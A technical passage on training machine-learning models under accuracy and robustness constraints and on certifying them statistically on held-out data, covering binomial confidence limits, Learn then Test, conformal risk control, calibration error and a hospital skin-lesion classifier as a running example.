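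Robey and colleagues conclude from the fixed-weight runs that DALE's robustness depends on updating the multiplier during training. The table supports this only weakly. A fixed weight of 0.1 was more accurate than DALE at level 0.5 on both clean and attacked images. Compared with DALE at level 0.8, it was 1.4 points more accurate on clean images and 0.6 points less accurate on attacked ones, so neither is clearly better. It also beat standard adversarial training on both measures, which suggests that much of DALE's advantage comes from the clean-loss term and the noisy search, which the fixed-weight version also uses.

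Only DALE at level 1.0 was clearly more robust than every fixed-weight run, and it had the lowest clean accuracy of the DALE models. A fixed weight below 0.1 might have matched it, since robust accuracy rose steadily as the weight fell from 0.5 to 0.1, but Robey and colleagues didn't test one. Raising the weight on clean images from 0.1 to 1.0 should have improved clean accuracy, but it lowered it by almost two points, possibly because a larger weight also makes the training steps larger. If so, a fair comparison would need a separate step size for each weight.

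The levels also lack the main practical advantage of constraints, which is that users can set them directly from a requirement. A hospital can say that it needs 85% clean accuracy, but it wouldn't know what cross-entropy it needs, so an engineer would have to try several levels to reach that accuracy, just as with penalty weights.

Chamon and colleagues tested the reverse form, which minimises the clean loss subject to a limit on the loss under attack:

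$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x,y;\theta)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_\delta L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Bigr]\le c.$$

This approach suits an engineer whose robustness requirement is fixed, whereas DALE suits one who can't accept a fall in ordinary performance. Chamon and colleagues used weaker attacks, with limits of 0.01 and 0.02, and reported a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than with adversarial training. But they also chose the levels by trial and error, and training took two to five times as many passes through the data as adversarial training. Their ordinary ResNet-18 reached only 85.4% clean accuracy, about ten points below Hou and Liu's, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a well-trained network would lose.

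In that experiment, the multiplier that rose above 200 belonged to the robustness constraint. It ended between 0 and 0.5, which suggests that by the end of training, robustness reduced accuracy on the training images only slightly. But a large network can often fit its training images both with and without an attack, so this doesn't show that the same holds for new images.

### When a penalty is good enough

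Ramirez and colleagues consider five arguments against their position and fully accept one, that a penalty suits a preference better than a constraint does. If a company would like a smaller model but has no fixed memory limit, any hard limit would be arbitrary, and a model just above it might be much more accurate.

Fixed penalties are also simple to use, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable model. Ramirez and colleagues reply that constrained training needs little extra software, and that an acceptable compromise may still miss a requirement. Their reply is strongest when training is expensive or there are several limits to meet. With one requirement and a small model, an engineer can train with a few different penalty weights, discard the models that miss the limit and keep the most accurate of the rest. This works as long as the engineer wrote down the limit beforehand.

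Critics also object that constrained problems are hard to solve. Training can oscillate, and damping the oscillation adds another number to tune. Ramirez and colleagues answer that using a penalty instead only moves the difficulty to choosing its weight. They recommend avoiding both constraints and penalties where possible by building the requirement into the model. Softmax does this for probabilities, which add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are. For requirements such as a maximum error rate, there is usually no way to do this.

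A model can meet a constraint on its training data and still violate it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer penalties. But an engineer can't take a settled multiplier as evidence that the deployed model will meet its limits.

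## Checking on held-out data that the bounds are met

To find out whether a model meets its limits, an engineer has to test it on labelled data it has not trained on. A model can meet a limit on this data by luck, and this becomes more likely with every extra model or threshold the engineer tries. Statistical tests can account for luck, but using them requires more data or giving up some accuracy.

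### Choosing a model under constraints

The procedure has four steps.

1. Before seeing any results, the people responsible for the system fix the constraint levels and decide how strong the evidence has to be.
2. The engineer runs every candidate on a calibration set and discards those that the data do not show to meet every level.
3. The engineer picks the remaining candidate with the highest headline accuracy.
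4. The engineer tests that candidate on a validation set that played no part in the choice.

Suppose a hospital requires that at most 5% of its skin-lesion classifier's answers be wrong. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, and an engineer tries ten thresholds on 2,500 calibration images. The table shows three of them. The other seven are either above 0.90 or below 0.75.

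| Threshold | Answers given | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 70.2% |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 76 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 77.0% |
| 0.75 | 2,100 | 95 | 4.5% | 5.3% | 80.2% |

All three observed error rates are below 5%, and the loosest threshold has the highest headline accuracy. But its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.3%, so the engineer can't use it. If the engineer judges each threshold separately, the best permitted one is 0.80, which has a headline accuracy 3.2 points lower.

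The final test matters because the best measured accuracy among the candidates is often partly due to luck. The test can also reveal mistakes, such as calibration images that were in the training data. But if the chosen candidate fails and the engineer tries the next one on the same validation set, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the overall chance can approach 15% after three attempts.

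### Exact limits on an error rate

Suppose a model makes 90 errors in 2,000 answers, an observed rate of 4.5%. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of k or fewer errors in n answers would be

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j}.$$

For ε = 5% and n = 2,000, a model with an error rate exactly at the limit has a 16.5% chance, about one in six, of making k = 90 errors or fewer. A one-sided 95% test requires this chance to be at most 5%, so a model with 90 errors fails.

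The 95% upper limit is the error rate ε at which the chance of seeing so few errors falls to exactly 5%. At any higher error rate, that chance is smaller.

| Errors in 2,000 answers | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate is 5% | 95% upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 3.80% | 0.6% | 4.58% | Pass |
| 83 | 4.15% | 4.2% | 4.96% | Pass |
| 90 | 4.50% | 16.5% | 5.34% | Fail |

The largest number of errors that passes is 83. With 84, the chance is 5.3%.

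A model that fails the test may still meet the limit. The best estimate of the error rate for the model with 90 errors is still 4.5%, and if that rate held, the model would pass with a little over 5,000 answers. Small test sets can't show much either way. Even a model with no errors needs at least 59 answers to pass a 5% limit, because 0.95 to the power 58 is still above 0.05.

### Learn then Test

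Testing many candidates makes a false pass more likely. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) give the example of 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general way to control this risk. The engineer first assumes that every candidate breaks the limit, and calculates a p-value for each one. For an error rate, the p-value is the chance in the table above, calculated at the limit. The engineer then corrects for the number of candidates and keeps those that still pass.

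If δ is the permitted chance of a mistake, such as 5%, the guarantee is that

$$P(\text{every candidate kept meets the limit})\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. The examples in that set must be independent and come from the same source as the inputs the deployed model receives. The guarantee covers all the kept candidates at once, so the engineer can use the same data to choose the most accurate one.

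The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates. With ten thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.5%, which allows 75 errors in 2,000 answers instead of 83. The 0.80 threshold gave 76 errors and has a p-value of 0.63%, so it fails. The engineer has to use 0.90, and headline accuracy falls from 77.0% to 70.2%.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The engineer tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Provided the stricter thresholds pass, testing continues through 0.90 and 0.80, which also pass, and stops at 0.75, which fails. The engineer needs no correction for multiple tests because the procedure can keep a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance.

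The engineer has to fix the order without looking at the calibration results. A very strict first threshold can end the sequence immediately, because it can't pass if it leaves fewer than 59 answers. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their method to abstention on ImageNet, they left out thresholds that left fewer than 25 answers. Their limit was 15% with δ = 10%, so a threshold could pass with 15 answers if none were wrong.

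A system with several requirements needs no extra correction for having more than one. The engineer takes the largest of a candidate's p-values as its overall p-value. If the candidate breaks any limit, the p-value for that limit has at most a 5% chance of being 5% or less, and the overall p-value can't be smaller than that one. A candidate with p-values of 1% for its error rate and 3% for its robust accuracy therefore passes at the 5% level.

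### An experiment with twelve candidates

Farzaneh and Simeone compared Learn then Test with the usual practice of choosing the candidate with the lowest observed error rate. They used 12 versions of a simple classifier for pictures of clothing, with an error limit of 20% and δ = 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the usual practice exceeded the limit in 53% of runs and Learn then Test in 3%.

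The comparison shows less about choosing between models than it seems to. Like the usual practice, Learn then Test picked the candidate with the lowest observed error rate in this experiment, but only from those it kept. All 12 candidates had the same number of calibration images, so the one with the lowest error rate also had the smallest p-value. Learn then Test therefore either picks the same candidate as the usual practice or picks none, so its advantage must come from the runs in which it returned no model.

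Returning no model is often the right result, but somebody has to plan for it. The hospital might keep its present procedure or collect more data.

### Testing while data arrive

An engineer may want to test after every new batch of labelled cases and stop as soon as the model passes. With ordinary p-values, each test gives the model another chance to pass by luck. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an alternative, e-values, which resemble the winnings from a series of bets against the assumption that the model breaks its limit.

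For a 5% limit, the engineer could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.0125 for every right answer and by 0.7625 for every wrong one. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.95\times1.0125+0.05\times0.7625=1,$$

so the stake doesn't grow on average. If the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the engineer looks. The model passes when the stake reaches 20.

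After 2,000 answers with 76 errors, the stake is about 27, so the model passes. At that point, the stake would still be at least 20 with up to 77 errors, whereas a single test planned in advance would allow up to 83. The engineer gives up some sensitivity to be able to stop early.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs less margin. Their method extends split conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a model fails to mark. If each loss Lᵢ is between 0 and 1, the engineer chooses the least cautious setting for which

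$$\frac{L_1+\dots+L_n+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where α is the limit. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next case. With 999 calibration scans and a 10% limit, the losses can add up to at most 99, so the observed average must be at most 9.91%.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as in split conformal prediction. Some calibration sets will therefore still lead to settings with an expected loss above 10%. Learn then Test instead limits how often that happens.

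In an experiment on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the measured share exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images, but a hospital that calibrates its system once would have little assurance that the resulting setting met the limit.

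The method also requires a loss that never rises when the setting becomes more cautious. The error rate among answered inputs does not meet this requirement. If one of ten answers is wrong, the error rate is 10%, but withholding one of the right answers raises it to 11.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail badly for such losses.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* extends the method to this case by adding an allowance for instability. Suppose that removing one calibration example moves the threshold past at most K other examples, and that the model answers a share c of inputs. The error rate among answered inputs is then at most

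$$\alpha+\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{c\,(n+1)}.$$

The paper leaves out the division by c, but its definition of the loss requires it. With a 5% target, 1,999 calibration examples, an average K of 5 and an 80% answer rate, the bound is about 5.6%. The engineer would have to set a target below 5% to guarantee 5%. Learn then Test doesn't need a lower target, because it tests each threshold's error rate directly.

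### Why ECE makes a poor limit

Measured expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on the number of test cases and on how the engineer groups them, so a requirement that ECE be at most 0.02 is less clear than a limit on errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a measured ECE above zero, because chance makes the share of right answers in each group differ from the average confidence, and these differences don't cancel.

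For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences close to q and M groups of equal size, the average measured ECE on N cases is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)M}{N}}.$$

The table gives the result for confidences close to 80%.

| Test cases | Average ECE, 10 groups | Average ECE, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.097 |
| 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

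With 2,000 cases, the perfectly calibrated model's measured ECE would on average exceed a limit of 0.02 under either grouping. A developer could lower the ECE by using fewer groups, but this can hide real errors. Merging the two groups in the first calibration example would lower its ECE from 0.11 to 0.07.

A usable limit on expected calibration error (ECE) has to specify the formula, how predictions are grouped, the number of test cases, and a method for calculating an upper confidence limit. The binomial test doesn't apply because ECE is not a count of errors.

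Requirements based on counts or averages are easier to check. A hospital could require that at most 10% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence are wrong, and use the binomial test. It could also limit the Brier score, which is an average of scores between 0 and 1. For such averages, Learn then Test can use a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality,

$$p=e^{-2n(\alpha-\hat R)^2},$$

where α is the limit and R̂ is an observed average below it. With 2,000 cases, the observed Brier score has to be at least 0.027 below the limit to pass at 95% confidence.

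### A five-point limit on lost accuracy

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) used a fixed limit to choose between robust models. A place-recognition model locates a photograph by finding the most similar image in a database of known locations. Kira and colleagues started with two accurate models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, which failed on almost every photograph that an attacker had altered by at most 1/255.

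The researchers decided before the experiments that robustness training could lower clean accuracy by at most five percentage points. They checked each model every three epochs (passes through the training data) on 2,000 validation photographs and kept the most robust copy within that limit. They measured robustness as the average accuracy under attacks of size 2/255 and 4/255.

The ARAFT method trains the model to rank a correct location first even when an attacker alters the photograph. It also penalises the model when its internal representation of the altered photograph moves away from the original model's representation of the unaltered photograph. Plain adversarial training in this study had no such penalty.

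| Model and training | Clean points lost | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 4.6 | 47.3 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 4.7 | 55.3 |
| SuperVLAD, best plain training within 10 points | at most 10 | 21.7 |
| BoQ, best plain training within 10 points | at most 10 | 28.7 |

In Kira and colleagues' experiments, plain adversarial training produced no copy of either model that stayed within the five-point limit on lost clean accuracy. At the first check it had already lost 9.5 points on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ, so the selection rule returned the original models, whose robust score was zero. Comparing only the highest robust scores would have favoured plain training, which eventually reached 56.1 and 58.3, but it first overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points of clean accuracy.

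However, Kira and colleagues applied the limit to the observed loss, not to its upper confidence bound. A loss of 4.6 points on 2,000 photographs means 92 fewer right answers. Even if the new model got no photograph right that the original got wrong, the binomial test would allow a loss of at most 83 right answers. Any such gains would make the difference noisier, so the test would allow a smaller loss. Kira and colleagues therefore did not show that either ARAFT model met the limit at 95% confidence, even before allowing for the number of copies they checked.

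The test sets revealed a larger problem.

| Photographs | Clean points lost, SuperVLAD | Clean points lost, BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Pitts30k, street scenes | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| MSLS, same source but new cities | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| SPED, changing seasons and light | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| Nordland, a railway in different seasons | 17.0 | 18.8 |

Some of this loss comes from the retraining itself, since retraining SuperVLAD in the same way without attacks lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points on MSLS and 6.5 on Nordland. No confidence calculation on the validation set could have predicted a loss of more than 20 points on SPED, because the calculation assumes that new photographs come from the same source as the validation set. Kira and colleagues recommend measuring the loss on data from the place where the system will operate.

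### Who sets the levels

The hospital's 5% limit is a judgement about acceptable harm, so an engineer shouldn't set it alone. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how designers can choose an accuracy target. They train a component on increasing amounts of data and plot its accuracy, then weigh the cost of collecting more data against the harm from errors and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. For example, a car's camera can be less accurate if a second sensor catches its mistakes.

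The report recommends that a separate team check the finished system with data the team has collected itself. This team should measure error rates and calibration in each operating scenario, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing, and dangerous scenarios should have stricter limits.

Checking scenarios separately takes much more data. With 100 cases in a scenario, a model passes a 5% limit only if it makes at most one error. A model with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 74% of the time. It would pass all of 20 such scenarios only 0.2% of the time, even though its error rate in each is a fifth of the limit. With 500 cases per scenario, the model could make up to 16 errors in each and would almost always pass all 20.

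The law leaves much of this choice to developers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no numerical levels. The provider has to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them, but Article 15 doesn't specify how many test cases must support the figures.

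These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

A useful record of a requirement contains enough detail for somebody else to repeat the check. For the skin-lesion classifier, the hospital could write:

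- **Requirement:** at most 5% of the answers given are wrong.
- **Patients:** adults photographed at the hospital's own clinics with its current cameras.
- **Evidence:** a one-sided 95% upper limit below 5%, from at least 2,000 answers on images unused in training or selection.
- **If no model passes:** doctors continue to examine every image.
- **Approval:** the name of the person who accepted the limit, the date and the reason.

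The hospital should also record when it will repeat the check, since a new camera or a different mix of patients can make the old result irrelevant.

### Do limits encourage models that barely pass?

The most accurate candidate that meets a limit tends to be close to that limit. The hospital's procedure chose a threshold with 76 errors over one with 45, and both ARAFT models used more than 90% of their five-point allowance.

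Requiring a confidence limit creates some margin. The table shows how often models with different true error rates would pass the 5% test with 2,000 answers.

| True error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5.0% | 4% |
| 4.5% | 24% |
| 4.0% | 66% |
| 3.5% | 95% |

A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a model well below the limit. But this margin shrinks as the test set grows. With 20,000 answers, an observed rate of about 4.7% is enough to pass. A hospital that needs a permanent safety margin should set a lower limit instead of relying on a small test set.

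The objection is strongest when reducing errors further below the limit would still reduce harm. The hospital can then weight errors and referrals by harm and choose the passing candidate with the lowest total, instead of the most accurate one. Suppose a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as referring a patient to a doctor. If each referral counts as 1, the 0.90 threshold, with 45 errors and 700 referrals, has a total of 1,150. The 0.80 threshold, with 76 errors and 500 referrals, has a total of 1,260, so the 0.90 threshold is better. If an error were only five times as harmful as a referral, the totals would be 925 and 880, and the 0.80 threshold would be better. The 5% limit still rules out candidates that the hospital would never accept, however few referrals they produce.

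### Setting levels before seeing the trade-off

People often can't judge what level is sensible until they know what they would have to give up to meet it. A hospital might ask for a 1% error rate and then learn that the classifier could meet it only by referring most patients to a doctor. Kira and colleagues had some guidance for their five-point limit because earlier methods for robust image search had lost about 15 to 26 points on two standard datasets. A new task may have no such figures.

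The engineer can draw the trade-off curve on one set of data and test on another. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) use this split to reduce the number of settings they have to test. On the first part of the data, they find the settings that no other setting beats on every measure. They order these settings by how likely each is to pass, then apply fixed-sequence testing on the second part. They use the method to make language models run faster while limiting the loss of accuracy.

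The method assumes the limits are already fixed, but the hospital could use the first part of the data to choose them. It would look at the curve, decide how many referrals it can handle, and record the limit before anyone examines the second part. Splitting the data leaves fewer answers in each part, so the observed error rate must be lower to pass. If 4,000 answers become two sets of 2,000, the largest observed error rate that passes a 5% limit falls from about 4.4% to 4.15%.

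Changing a level after the final test is harder to justify. Suppose the hospital had tested only the 0.75 threshold, found an upper limit of 5.3%, and then raised its requirement to 5.5%. The 5.3% figure would still be valid, because it doesn't depend on the requirement. But the requirement would no longer restrict the choice of model, because the hospital adjusted it to fit the result. Lowering the required confidence from 95% to 80% would be worse because, as Farzaneh and Simeone point out, the guarantee from an ordinary p-value holds only if the tester chooses the permitted chance of error before seeing the data.

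Sometimes a hospital has a good reason to revise a level, such as a shortage of doctors that has made referrals more dangerous. It should then record the old level, the new one and the reason, and test the model again on fresh data.
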